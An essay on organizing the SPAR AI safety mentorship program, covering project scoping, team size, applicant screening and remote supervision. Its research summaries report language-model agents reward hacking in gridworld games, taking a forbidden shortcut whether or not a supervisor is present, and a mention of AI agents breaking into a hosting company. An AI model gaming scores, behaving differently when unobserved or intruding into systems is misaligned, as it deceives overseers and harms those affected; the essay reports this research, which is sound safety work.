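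Once the project starts, mentees will usually know about a problem before the organizers do. It is better to first ask them at the end of the second week than to wait for midterm feedback, when half of a three-month project has gone. A couple of factual questions will do: has the mentor met you individually, and do you know what to work on next? Mentees may hesitate to criticize someone whose recommendation they want, so the organizer should promise not to pass on their answers with names attached.

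The written reports that SPAR requires from mentees can also help organizers spot problems with mentors, if someone reads them. A single mentee who falls behind may be busy or unsuited to the work. If everyone on a team is waiting for the same decision in two consecutive reports, the mentor is probably the cause, and the organizer should call the mentor that week.

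## Choosing and scoping projects

Even a good mentor can propose a project that no part-time team could finish. Organizers should catch this before they advertise the project, when changing the plan takes only the mentor's time. Once mentees start, changing it also takes time away from their research.

### The tests for a proposal

SPAR tells mentors that a project has to fit three months at 5 to 20 hours a week per mentee, with a team small enough for the mentor to supervise comfortably. It also needs a clear theory of change, meaning the steps by which it could reduce a catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It should fall within technical safety, policy, strategy, security or biosecurity, and it normally can't involve laboratory work because everyone works remotely.

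SPAR's list of spring 2026 projects includes one whose theory of change is easy to follow. Aidan O'Gara of Oxford University wanted to find out how well anyone can locate the world's AI chips. Governments would need to know this to check whether other countries were keeping to an AI agreement, and they may be more willing to sign one they can check. The team would supply only the information about chips, but a reader can see how the rest would follow and dispute any step.

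Other projects on the list fit the test less easily. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London proposed to study whether students are already avoiding subjects such as law and creative writing because of AI. The project is sensible and has data ready to use, but its public summary doesn't connect it to a catastrophe. Work on AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that people should protect, has a similar problem because it concerns harm to AI systems rather than risks from them. SPAR's broader invitation that round, for anything that would help advanced AI go well, seems a better guide to what it accepts.

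Biosecurity projects must have some chance of helping against biological attacks that AI makes easier, but they don't have to be about AI. For example, James Montavon of Blueprint Biosecurity proposed finding incentives for better indoor air quality, which should slow the spread of engineered viruses as well as natural ones.

SPAR states the laboratory rule in its note on biosecurity, but some hardware projects raise the same difficulty. Gabriel Kulp, who works at RAND and mentors in a personal capacity, offered a project on inferring what a model is doing from the radio signals, power use or sound of its chips. Someone presumably has to take the measurements near the chips. Before accepting such a project, an organizer should ask who has the equipment and what the other mentees will do while that person uses it.

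SPAR's published tests don't include AI Safety Camp's question about what harm a project might cause. That question would be worth adding, because several spring 2026 teams planned to develop new attacks on AI systems. Safety research can also accidentally speed up AI development, a risk that Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen proposed to study in the same round.

### How the range of topics grew

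None of the 11 projects BASIS listed for the 2023 pilot was about policy, and most required strong experience with deep learning or reinforcement learning, so a law student would have had little to apply for.

By autumn 2025, SPAR had more than 80 projects, over 30 of them on policy. For spring 2026, it also invited work on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over what they do. Alex Mark, of the ERA:AI fellowship, proposed studying this through the history of how Japan's samurai lost their position after 1868.

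When it opened applications for that round, SPAR gave these counts by area. The examples come from the project list.

| Area | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, evaluations and control | About 58 | A test of whether language models let people shut them down |
| Policy and governance | About 45 | How California should enforce SB 53, its new AI law |
| Security | About 21 | Finding out whether someone has tampered with a model's training data |
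| Mechanistic interpretability (how neural networks work inside) | 18 | A detailed study of networks with a single layer |
| Biosecurity | 11 | Software that spots virus-like genetic sequences for early warning of a pandemic |
| Philosophy of AI | 7 | What a model treats as its "self" |
| AI welfare | 6 | Whether AI systems should have economic rights |

These figures add up to 166, although the list has only 137 projects, because many projects carry several labels. The project on economic rights, for instance, comes under AI welfare, national policy, societal impacts and the economics of AI. The table therefore shows how many projects touch each area, and its figures can't be treated as shares of a whole.

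A wide range of topics lets lawyers, economists and biologists take part, but it also makes proposals harder to judge. An organizer who knows machine learning can probably tell that an interpretability project is too big, but may not know whether three months is enough to build a virus detector. A program that adds a field should find at least one outside researcher to read proposals in that field.

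### How much work a team can do

Suppose a mentor takes four mentees who each work 10 hours a week for 13 weeks. Together they work 520 hours, the same as one person working full-time for those 13 weeks.

Much of that time goes to things other than research. A one-hour team meeting every week uses 52 of the mentees' hours, and a half-hour meeting with each mentee every two weeks uses another 12. If each mentee needs 30 hours to learn the tools and the background, that takes 120 more. If each also spends 15 hours on the final report and presentation, 276 hours remain for research, which is just under seven weeks of full-time work for one person. These allowances are guesses, but a mentor who plans to use all 520 hours for research will run late.

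How a project's hours are spread across weeks matters as much as the total number of hours. At 10 hours a week, learning the tools takes the first three weeks and writing takes the last week and a half. If a mentee can run an experiment, look at the result and fix the problem about once a week, the team gets about eight attempts. A full-time researcher could make that many in two weeks.

Projects therefore suit these programs best when the mentor has already made the difficult choices. A replication works well because the team can check its results against published ones and quickly notice setup mistakes. Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri offered a similar project for spring 2026, in which mentees would take a published method for making tests of AI models cheaper and apply it to two expensive safety tests.

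A literature review is also easy to divide. Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio planned to assess whether screening orders for synthetic DNA is likely to work by comparing it with three to five older systems of control, such as those for explosives. Four mentees could take one system each, and if one dropped out, the team would still cover three systems.

A single well-defined experiment can fit too. Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart proposed to test whether training a language model on writing about AI deception makes it more deceptive. The main comparison is clear from the start, and a negative result would still be interesting. Several mentors also marked part of their project as optional. For example, Maxime Riché and Daniel Tan planned to look for drawbacks in inoculation prompting, a technique meant to limit the bad behavior a model picks up in training, and for remedies only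 if things went well.

Short policy documents give a team even more room to adjust. Jérémy Andréoletti of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab wanted a series of one-page briefs on AI security for French officials. A slow team could write six instead of ten without making those six any less useful.

Projects that depend on other people's schedules are riskier. Dan Greene's project on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones, involved building relationships with scientists, policymakers and civil society groups. A mentee may still be getting to know these people when the round ends. A mentor on such a project should make introductions at the start and expect to maintain the relationships afterwards.

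Letting mentees choose the question also takes time. Tianyi Alex Qiu and Zhonghao He offered 40 candidate ideas on how AI affects what people know and believe. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute let applicants bring their own topic if it was close to his team's work. Scher's approach is probably easier to manage, because applicants who bring a topic have already done some of the scoping. A mentor who offers 40 ideas should have the team choose one in the first week.

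A mentor can fit a larger research agenda into the program by dividing it across rounds. Georg Lange's earlier SPAR team built AI agents that explain individual features inside a language model. For spring 2026, he proposed extending the work to circuits, which are groups of features that work together. The new team would start with tools and examples that the first team didn't have.

### When the plan changed in 2023

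Some pilot teams ended up studying something other than what their mentors had advertised. Leon Lang advertised his shutdown project as "RL Agents Evading Learned Shutdownability", meaning agents trained by reinforcement learning, but his team gave language models written scenarios instead.

Kellin Pelrine's project changed less. He had advertised work on misinformation in large datasets, but the paper's title also named GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, well after the semester had begun, so no mentor could have planned for it in January. Erik Jenner's literature review turned out much as advertised.

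The titles don't show why Lang's team changed direction, and a change isn't necessarily a sign of bad scoping. Testing written scenarios is usually much faster than training new agents, so the team may have made a sensible choice. An experimental project should leave room to change direction, especially when a new model could make the original question out of date. Organizers should ask mentors which part of the project would stay the same after such a change, which for Lang would have been the question about shutdown.

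### How many mentees to take

SPAR has grown mainly by adding projects, and the typical team has stayed small. The pilot averaged roughly three mentees per project. In spring 2025, about 160 mentees worked on 46 projects, or about 3.5 per project. For autumn 2025, SPAR expected over 200 mentees on 80 or more projects, so the average may have fallen to about 2.5.

Some mentors take more mentees. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI safety research group, led three SPAR projects with 15 mentees in total, an average of five per project.

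Three or four mentees is a good number for most projects. A team that size can carry on if one person leaves, and everyone can follow each other's work. A team of two loses half its labor when someone has exams. Each extra mentee adds hours of work but also needs training and a task that doesn't depend on someone else's. Mentors should write down what each person would do in the second week, and stop adding mentees when they run out of separate tasks.

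### Fifteen co-authors and one question

In autumn 2025, a SPAR team far larger than average studied whether people and an AI model can judge things better together than either can alone (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*). This matters for safety because people may need to check the work of AI systems that are usually more accurate than they are. If people and the AI make different mistakes, combining their answers well could catch more errors.

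Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind conceived the project, recruited for it and directed it. He had already worked on a similar study of fact-checking, in which the AI alone was right 87.7 percent of the time, people alone 80.6 percent and the combination 89.3 percent. The new team wanted to know whether the combination would also do better on other kinds of task.

The 15 other authors divided the work into fairly separate parts. Matthew Blanchard ran the study of human participants, from recruitment to statistics. Maja Pavlovic led work on one method of helping people with AI suggestions, and Edy Nastase built another. Eric Modesitt compared 39 ways of measuring the model's confidence, while others prepared datasets or studied where people and the model disagreed. If all 15 were mentees on SPAR's usual hours, they had a combined total of about 1,000 to 3,900 hours over 13 weeks.

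They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and deception detection. More than 420 people answered them online, with three to five answers per question. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and rated its own confidence. The team dropped one source because the model answered 98.3 percent of its questions correctly, leaving almost nothing for people to improve.

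On the 952 questions in the main test, the model's most common answer was right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for people's most common answer. The team then tried sending questions to people when the model's confidence was low. The best version reached 69.3 percent, only 0.4 percentage points better than the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9 percent of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones those were, no better than chance for detecting deception.

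Both kinds of help were tested on questions where the model had been least confident. With one kind, people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7. Most of the improvement came on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, people improved by only 5.3 points, which could easily have been chance.

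In the other method, the model split each question into smaller ones and passed the parts it had low confidence in to people. The paper's detailed results show that this lowered human accuracy from 35.2 to 29.5 percent by majority vote, although its introduction describes both methods as improving accuracy. The method helped with fact-finding and long documents but produced no correct answers on the 17 deception questions. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model would send people questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously.

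The project was ambitious for a three-month round, and the paper appeared in May 2026, about five months after the round ended. The team planned its sample carefully, using the earlier study to calculate that it needed 1,500 questions to detect the benefit of combining answers. But it later set aside 40 percent of its data to tune the methods, and the benefit was much smaller than in the earlier study. Xu and colleagues estimate that they had only about a 5 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. A short pilot on two or three of the sources might have revealed this earlier.

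Even so, the team found several specific problems that a later project could work on, such as the missing deception question. For spring 2026, Jain proposed a narrower project on identifying harmful conversations, which looks like a better size for a new team.

### Old games for new models

Another SPAR project needed only two authors, partly because they could reuse a test other researchers had built. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The project started from the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small games from 2017 in which an agent moves around a grid. Some of the games have two scores, one the agent sees and a hidden one for what the designers wanted.

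Çağatan and Zhao turned the grids into text and gave them to four language models. They told each model its position and the available moves, but not the aim of the game. They ran 100 attempts per game, of at most 50 moves each.

In one game, taking a forbidden shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one. In another game, the agent should let people interrupt it. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 did very well, but only because it mistook the interruption square for something to collect and walked into it.

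The boat race is less convincing as an example of reward hacking. GPT-5-mini earned only 9.4 visible points by repeatedly stepping on and off one rewarding square, while the Qwen3 model that completed laps earned 24.1. A model that was good at chasing the visible score would have completed laps, so GPT-5-mini may simply have been bad at the game.

Çağatan and Zhao also checked whether the models failed because nobody had told them the aim. When a weaker version of Qwen3 was told to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. The stronger version had reached 48.4 without being told. They conclude that unclear instructions aren't the main problem, but in this game the instructions closed more than half of the gap between the two versions, which seems too much to ignore.

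They then trained smaller Qwen models on the visible score. Training raised that score but didn't improve the hidden one, and sometimes made it worse. The models settled early on a strategy that scored reasonably well and never found the safer one. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor several changes to the training method fixed this. The budget allowed three runs of the largest model in only two of the four games.

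The project is a good example of scoping. The games already existed, and each gave its own result. The authors tested the four models before starting on training, which took the most resources, so they could have stopped after the tests and still had a paper.

### Making a large question small enough

Questions about AI welfare are much harder to fit into a few months, since nobody knows whether language models have any welfare to measure. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) addresses a manageable version of the question. Valen Tagliabue worked on it as a fellow in the Future Impact Group's spring 2025 round, with Leonard Dung as co-author.

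One study tested whether models' choices match their stated preferences. The models first described their preferences, then moved around a virtual environment and picked conversation topics. The study also tested whether costs and rewards changed these choices, and whether the models' answers to a questionnaire about things like autonomy and purpose in life stayed the same when it was reworded.

The models' stated preferences generally matched their behavior, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. Changes to the set-up also changed the answers. Tagliabue and Dung say they are uncertain whether their methods measure welfare at all. They are right to be uncertain, because a model could learn from human writing to describe preferences and act on them consistently without feeling anything. But they did answer the narrower question of whether the models act on the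 preferences they describe, and other researchers can repeat the tests on newer models.

Mentors of SPAR's welfare projects had done different amounts of this narrowing. Kairos recommended three of these projects to applicants in January 2026. For one, Arvo Muñoz Moran of Rethink Priorities already had a statistical model that combines expert evidence to estimate how likely an AI system is to be conscious. Mentees would change the model's assumptions and see how much the estimate moved, a task they could start in the first week.

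The other two were papers on whether AI systems should have economic rights or legal personhood. Reports like these can keep growing as long as the team finds more to read. The project on legal personhood planned to identify the main ways an AI system could become a legal person, then judge which are most likely to cause political disputes. It would help if the mentors and team agreed on a fixed number of these, perhaps four, before anyone starts writing.

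## Admitting mentees

SPAR applicants fill in a general form, then answer any questions for the projects they choose. Mentors decide independently, so the same person can get an interview for one project and be rejected for another.

### From application to interview

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes applying to five SPAR projects in the autumn 2025 round. Two of the projects had no questions of their own, and the other three asked for an essay in response to each prompt. Filling in the forms took eight hours in total. Two mentors then interviewed yeedrag for half an hour each, mostly about the project and what yeedrag had written. SPAR didn't ask for references.

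Mentors can start choosing mentees before applications close. In its guidance for an earlier round, SPAR promised mentors a table of their applicants early in the application period and let them interview people at any time. It expected mentors to contact all their candidates themselves unless they asked SPAR staff to send the messages. For spring 2026, SPAR told people to apply early because mentors were reviewing applications as they arrived.

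Rolling admission spreads out the work of reading applications, but it favors people who hear about the round early. The spring 2026 application window ran from mid-December to mid-January, when many students have exams or are traveling. A mentor can reduce this advantage by interviewing early applicants but holding half the places until the deadline.

The order of reading may also have mattered in the 2023 pilot, when mentors saw the Berkeley applications first. They accepted 17 of the 34 applicants from Berkeley (50 percent) and 21 of the 62 from elsewhere (34 percent). The organizers acknowledged the advantage in their SPAR report. But the numbers are small, and a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in eight if both groups had the same chance of acceptance.

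### Should organizers assign people instead?

Not every program lets mentors pick their teams. LASR Labs, a paid, in-person program in London, admits people first, has them form teams and then pairs each team with a project, according to yeedrag. Applicants don't have to write an essay for every mentor, but they could end up on a topic they don't care about, which was yeedrag's main objection.

MARS falls in between. It filters people on a general application, and only those who pass answer questions about projects. The first stage took yeedrag an hour and the second took two, so applicants who failed the first stage at least didn't waste much time. But yeedrag passed it and found that none of the projects appealed. Showing applicants the projects before the first stage would largely solve this.

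Unlike mentors choosing separately, organizers can judge everyone by the same standard, spread strong people across projects and notice when a good applicant has no offer. MATS lets mentors look beyond their own applicants, and one applicant, yeedrag, received a work test from a mentor they hadn't applied to.

Good evidence also supports scoring applicants by a fixed rule. A 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues found that formulas for combining information about candidates for jobs and university places predicted later performance better than experts' overall judgement did, even when the experts knew the job and the organization well. Mentors, not just organizers, can use such a formula by marking every answer on the same scale and adding up the marks.

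The case for letting mentors choose their mentees is that projects need different people. MATS introduced central review for its summer 2026 round and used a language model to score applicants. For machine learning research, the score was 50 percent research skills, 35 percent technical skills and 15 percent soft skills. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* (2026) compares those scores with how 25 mentors or mentor groups ranked their favorite applicants. The correlations ran from +0.88 (almost the same order) to −0.60 (closer to the reverse). Most of the mentors ranked fewer than ten people, so some of the extreme results are probably luck, but luck is unlikely to explain all of the variation.

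Applications don't seem to predict research performance very well. In an unsigned analysis, MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three successive rounds. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. The test may still be useful for screening out bad programmers, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and few of them can have been bad programmers. But the result suggests that an organizer shouldn't choose between two competent programmers based on their test scores.

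Letting mentors choose their mentees is the better default for SPAR. A researcher who has given up evenings to supervise a project won't want a mentee they didn't choose, and no single score would suit applicants to both a law project and a virus detector project. But the organizers should still look for strong applicants whom no mentor has picked.

### What the acceptance rates show

Kairos counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in autumn 2025, or 3.9 per project, compared with the 2.5 implied by SPAR's estimate before the round. If each mentor took four mentees, the acceptance rate would be 1.6 percent on the most popular project, which had 249 applicants, and 80 percent on the least popular, which had five. The mentor with five applicants might also find none of them suitable.

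SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives the share of people who got into at least one project that round, grouped by how many they had applied to. The share rose from 13 percent for one or two projects to 33 percent for six to ten. If every application had the same independent chance *p* of success, someone who sent *n* applications would get at least one acceptance with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses this simple model to give estimates of *p* for each group, first using a number of applications near the middle of the group's range, then the largest and smallest numbers in it.

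| Projects applied to | Accepted by at least one | Implied *p* at the middle | Implied *p* across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 9% (*n* = 1.5) | 6.7–13% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 5.4% (*n* = 4) | 4.4–7.2% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 4.9% (*n* = 8) | 3.9–6.5% |

At the middle values, each application seems less likely to succeed when people send more of them. If the 9 percent chance had held for everyone, about 52 percent of those who sent eight applications would have got in somewhere, rather than 33 percent.

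This pattern may arise because people apply first to the projects that suit them best, or because they rush their later essays. Or the later applications may be just as good, but one person's results aren't independent, because a weak applicant tends to get rejected everywhere. For example, if half of all applicants had no chance and the rest had an 18 percent chance with each application, the same calculation would give about 9 percent for the first group and 6 percent for the last.

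The fall might not be real. If people in the three groups had mostly sent two, three and six applications, the implied chances would be 6.7, 7.2 and 6.5 percent, which is nearly flat. SPAR could settle this by publishing the rate for each exact number of applications.

The figures also don't show that sending eight applications instead of two would raise a person's chance from 13 to 33 percent. People who apply widely may have more free time, broader skills or more determination. Some may also send the same weak answers to everyone. An extra application can only help the person who sends it, as SPAR says, but if everyone sent twice as many, mentors would have twice as much to read and about the same number of people would get in.

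### Six thousand applications

For autumn 2026, Kairos reported 6,000 applications to SPAR, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It didn't say whether someone who applied to five projects counted once or five times, which greatly affects the acceptance rate.

The figures make more sense as counts of people. In mid-2026, Kairos' *Head of Talent Operations* put a SPAR round at more than 400 mentees. That is about 17 percent of 2,400, close to the 18 percent that yeedrag reported for autumn 2025. At 18 percent, the 309 mentees in that round would have come from about 1,700 applicants.

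The 2,400 figure for spring 2026 probably counts people, not project applications. If it counted project applications and the average person had sent three, only 800 people would have applied, less than half as many as in the previous round, and SPAR would have accepted half of them. That seems very unlikely when Kairos was reporting rapid growth.

If 6,000 people applied for autumn 2026, the 500 or more mentees Kairos expected would be at least 8 percent of them, and 600 mentees would be 10 percent. SPAR's admission rate would then be about half what it was before, and SPAR would not be much easier to get into than MATS, which made offers to 5.7 percent of its applicants for summer 2026. These percentages are estimates, and they would be much too low if the 6,000 were project applications rather than people.

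Kairos thought that many more of the new applications were weak. The number of strong ones had also grown, but more slowly. Many applicants said they had become interested because of recent developments, such as Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. People who have just heard about a problem will have less experience working on it, but some of them may be very good in a year.

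A pool like this takes much longer to read. Suppose 600 of the 2,400 earlier applicants were strong, and the number rose to 900 of 6,000. Mentors would have 50% more strong applicants to choose from, but would have to read nearly seven applications to find each one, instead of four. Even at three minutes each, reading 6,000 general forms would take 300 hours.

### Letting software do the first reading

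Kairos says the surge forced it to get better at automating its screening, but it hasn't said whether the software rejects people or only sorts them for mentors. MATS has published more detail. According to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 round. A language model first removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which left 1,991. Scoring then cut the number to 804, and mentors began reviewing applicants only at this point. They ranked 189, of whom 126 received offers.

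The scores predicted mentors' choices moderately well. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* (2026) examines 791 machine learning applicants whose applications reached mentors. An applicant whom at least one mentor ranked had a higher score than one whom no mentor ranked about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Across all machine learning applicants the figure was 82 percent, but that is partly circular, because mentors could not rank applicants whom the scores had already excluded.

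So programs can use a score like this to reject applicants who clearly aren't ready, but they shouldn't use it to choose among the rest. The benefit is mostly saved time. Mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, including one in which MATS had partly centralized its review. MATS didn't yet have ratings for summer 2026, the first round with fully central review.

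SPAR would need a different score, because a formula that gives half its weight to research skills would reject many of the beginners SPAR exists to help. A safer first screen would check whether applicants answered the application questions and have the skills required for at least one of their chosen projects.

An organizer should also check the people the software rejects, because mentors never see them and so can't notice its mistakes. If it rejects 3,000 applicants, for example, the organizer could send a random 150 of them to mentors without marking them as rejected. With more than 100 projects, this would add only a few applications for each mentor to read. If mentors wanted to interview many of the 150, the screen would be too strict.

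### Sharing applicants between programs

Rejected applicants can still be useful to other programs. *Head of Talent Operations* describes Talent Commons, a database that Kairos is building so that programs such as MATS, GovAI and Horizon (which places people in US policy jobs) can tell each other about promising people. Several US organizations were testing the database by the time Kairos announced its new funding. Candidates would be able to see their full profiles, add to them and leave the database at any time. Kairos hopes that the database will eventually support a single application system for several research programs.

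This could help many people who narrowly miss a place. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 review of rejection letters from more than 20 organizations, separates these near misses from people who need more training and people who applied to the wrong kind of program. SPAR already identifies some near misses, because it has a special letter for the top 10 percent of the applicants it rejects. The review suggests referring near misses directly to other programs, but its author doubts that programs would trust each other's judgement or have time to arrange the referrals. A shared database should at least reduce the time needed.

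Sharing applicants' records between programs could also spread mistakes. If five programs can see that SPAR rejected someone, all five may become a little more doubtful about that person, even though the mentor may just have wanted an economist. Talent Commons should share recommendations and keep rejections private. Programs should also ask for permission to share applicants' information on the application form, since few people will look for a profile they don't know they have.

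### How programs lose good applicants

Famous mentors attract more good people than they can take. SPAR's most popular project had 249 applicants, while another mentor had only five. If 20 of the 249 were excellent and the mentor had four places, the mentor had to turn away 16 excellent people. SPAR now puts a "Fewer applications" badge on less popular projects. It could also ask each oversubscribed mentor to name five people they would have taken with more room, then offer those people to mentors who still had places. SPAR would need only a spreadsheet and the applicants' permission to do this.

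Mentors also filter for narrow skills. SPAR warns that brilliant applicants may miss out because a mentor wants a particular programming language or experience in a certain field. A commenter on *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* wrote approvingly that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about the ability to carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. This preference is reasonable for a three-month project, but mentors should require only the skills a mentee needs on the first day, since a good programmer can learn an unfamiliar software library in a week or two.

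Programs lose some applicants through administrative errors. SPAR's first email to yeedrag was a rejection from all five projects. The two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag then wrote to ask whether they had got in, and were surprised to learn of the rejection. The mentors had apparently misunderstood how the selection worked. Kairos offered yeedrag a place after they spoke. An applicant whose interviewers hadn't written would probably have assumed that the interviews went badly. Before sending rejections, organizers should list everyone who was interviewed but has no offer, and ask each mentor to confirm the decision.

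Applicants can guard against some of this. Someone with a free weekend can sensibly apply to about five projects, the number yeedrag recommends, as long as no more than one or two have famous mentors. It helps to check for the badge again near the deadline, because projects that carry it can fill quickly. SPAR advises applicants to name the tools, models and papers they have worked with, and to explain both what a proposed experiment is and why it would work. Applicants should write the answers themselves, because MATS's analysis found signs that its reviewers marked people down for text that a detector classed as AI-written, even without an explicit rule against it.

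SPAR suggests that rejected technical applicants take ARENA, a course in machine learning for AI safety, or try to reproduce a published paper. Rejected policy applicants can start a blog or write a class paper on AI policy, which gives them a writing sample for the next round. Anyone who had an interview and then received a general rejection should send the mentor a short, polite email to check that the rejection was intended.

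## Supervising projects at a distance, from first meeting to Demo Day

Once mentors have chosen their teams, they do most of the supervising themselves. SPAR's organizers follow the projects mainly through reports and occasional conversations. Remote mentors can't see when somebody has spent all afternoon on the same error message, as they could in a shared office. They have to ask, because people who are new to research often don't know whether being stuck is normal.

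### The weekly routine

Besides the weekly team meeting and regular individual meetings, SPAR expects mentors to keep in touch through a chat service such as Slack or Signal and to set up some kind of task list. The format is up to each team.

At the first meeting, the team should agree on a regular meeting time, which can be difficult in a program with mentees in 55 countries. When it is 7 a.m. in California in winter, it is 3 p.m. in London and 11 p.m. in Singapore. A team spread across all three has to give someone a bad hour or alternate between two times. Everyone should also leave with a small task to finish before the second meeting. The mentor needs to know in the first week if a mentee can't run the code or access the model.

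In team meetings, the mentor can see whether people agree on the plan and whose work is holding up someone else's. But few beginners will admit in front of the others that they are lost. A mentee is more likely to say in an individual check-in that exams start in two weeks, or that they never understood the method.

The task list and chat channel help between meetings. A task that stays open for three weeks is probably too big, or nobody is working on it. Chat is most useful for small questions. A mentee working ten hours a week may get only about eight attempts at an experiment in the whole round, and can easily lose one by waiting six days to ask a question at the next meeting.

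Regular meetings also put some pressure on people to do the work. According to the essay *Do not try to write your first research publication as a…*, people who work alone have only their own motivation, and may get depressed and give up when they are stuck. Fellows tell their team each week what they will do before the next call. This pressure seems especially important for SPAR, whose mentees are unpaid and can leave at any time.

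### What mentors and mentees have found

*Retrospective 12 sic months since MIRI* describes one SPAR mentor's experience supervising four mentees. The application process "felt great" and took a few hours of preparation, and all four mentees seemed quite competent. Once the project started, the mentor found that managing research "is actually hard." The mentor wanted to make full use of everyone's time, but this competed with the project's intended output.

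A common problem for new managers is that the most useful next step may be one that only one person can do, while three others wait. A mentor can prepare by keeping a short list of useful tasks that don't depend on anyone else, such as checking a dataset by hand or reproducing a published result.

A mentee named Noah had a better experience, according to a testimonial on SPAR's website. His mentor worked closely with the team from the beginning, introduced people to his contacts and offered one-on-one meetings, even while starting an important new job. SPAR's (2025) project list for its May 2025 Demo Day shows 17 mentees and two mentors on Noah's team. Meeting each mentee for half an hour every two weeks would have taken the mentors more than four hours a week between them. If mentees had to ask for these meetings, the confident ones probably got more. On a team that size, a mentor should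 book the first meeting with each person.

The largest team on the list had 24 mentees and two mentors. If all 26 people shared a one-hour meeting equally, each would speak for just over two minutes. A team that size needs smaller groups with their own meetings, and someone in each group who reports to the mentors. Most teams didn't have this problem, since the median team had three mentees.

Detailed public accounts of SPAR projects that stalled seem to be rare. People have more reason to write about projects that worked. Organizers would do well to ask a few teams that stopped early to write a page about what happened, anonymously if they prefer.

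### Midterm and final reports

In spring 2024, SPAR asked for a midterm report in mid-April and a final report by May 31, with separate feedback reports at about the same times. Keeping the feedback separate is sensible because a mentee may write in the team's report that everything is going well, knowing the mentor will read it, then admit in private feedback that the mentor has missed three meetings.

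The stated purpose of the reports has changed. For spring 2025, SPAR made midterm and final reports mandatory because it wanted mentors and mentees to have something to show for their work. For spring 2026, it presented regular written reports as a way to make sure mentees made steady progress. One report can't serve both purposes very well, because a mentee writing for future employers should make the project look finished, while organizers need to know if the main experiment hasn't run yet.

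The midterm report is also the last good chance to make a large change. The spring 2026 round reached its halfway point around April 1. If organizers took a week to read the reports and contact a struggling team, that team would have had about five and a half weeks left, or around 55 hours per mentee at ten hours a week. That is enough to finish a smaller version of the project but rarely enough to start a new one. Organizers should therefore use the report to ask what the team expected to have by now and what it will drop if the next step takes twice as long as planned.

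The final report arrives too late for the organizers to rescue the project, but they can use it to check whether the team answered the question the mentor advertised, which is useful when the same mentor applies again. If the project failed, the report may be the only record of what the team tried, and a page on why the method didn't work could save the next team a month.

### How closely organizers should watch

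During the 2023 pilot, the Berkeley organizers left projects almost entirely to the mentors. In their SPAR report, they said that next time they wanted to stay better informed and help teams correct course. Oxford's organizers took a larger part in assigning tasks, so they were better placed to notice trouble, such as earlier tasks left unfinished.

The results can't settle which approach produces better research, because some of Oxford's participants worked full time and Berkeley's list of write-ups was incomplete.

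Active oversight takes more time as a program grows. At one hour per project per week, an organizer would spend five hours on Oxford's five teams and 12 on Berkeley's 12. The 137 projects in SPAR's spring 2026 list would take 137 hours, more than three full-time jobs. The organizers would also have to understand each project well enough to suggest tasks, and a bad suggestion from someone who runs the program could be worse than none. Mentors who joined because SPAR promised them control might not welcome the oversight.

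A large program can leave the research to mentors and still check that each project is progressing. Every team could send a short update every two weeks with the date of its last meeting, one thing it finished and anything it is waiting for. At five minutes each, an organizer could read all 137 updates in under 12 hours. Half-hour calls with the 20 teams that looked worst would take another ten hours. One person could do this, and it would be little burden on most teams.

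Organizers can also see problems across teams that no single mentor can. Twelve names appear on more than one team in the May 2025 list, and one appears on three. A mentor might know only that a mentee had become slow to reply, while an organizer could see that the same person was late on two other projects.

SPAR has had limited staff time for this work. In autumn 2025, Kairos advertised for a part-time contractor to meet participants one-on-one, run workshops, organize meetups and help with Demo Day, working at least seven hours a week. A 15-minute conversation with each of that round's 309 mentees would have taken about 77 hours, which is all of the contractor's minimum hours for 11 weeks. Kairos has since acknowledged that SPAR has outgrown its staff time. Its planned research managers should help, but a few managers still couldn't supervise every project the way Oxford's organizers did.

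### Lessons from the pilot about preparation

Some of the pilot's problems during the semester came from decisions made before it began. One organizer did most of the work, partly because so many messages needed quick answers that there was never a good time to hand them over. A program can avoid this by giving each project two contacts from the start and keeping its email in a shared inbox, so that either contact can take over when the other has exams.

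The organizers also began planning only about a month ahead, which left them little time to advertise. At another computer science club's event, one organizer met students who thought the program sounded good but had already filled their semester.

A late start can do more damage in a shorter program. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* is an organizer's account of a program planned for up to five weeks that started two weeks late. About 15 of the 298 people who signed up took part. The organizer largely blames the delay, though signing up for an online program is easy and many people would have dropped out anyway.

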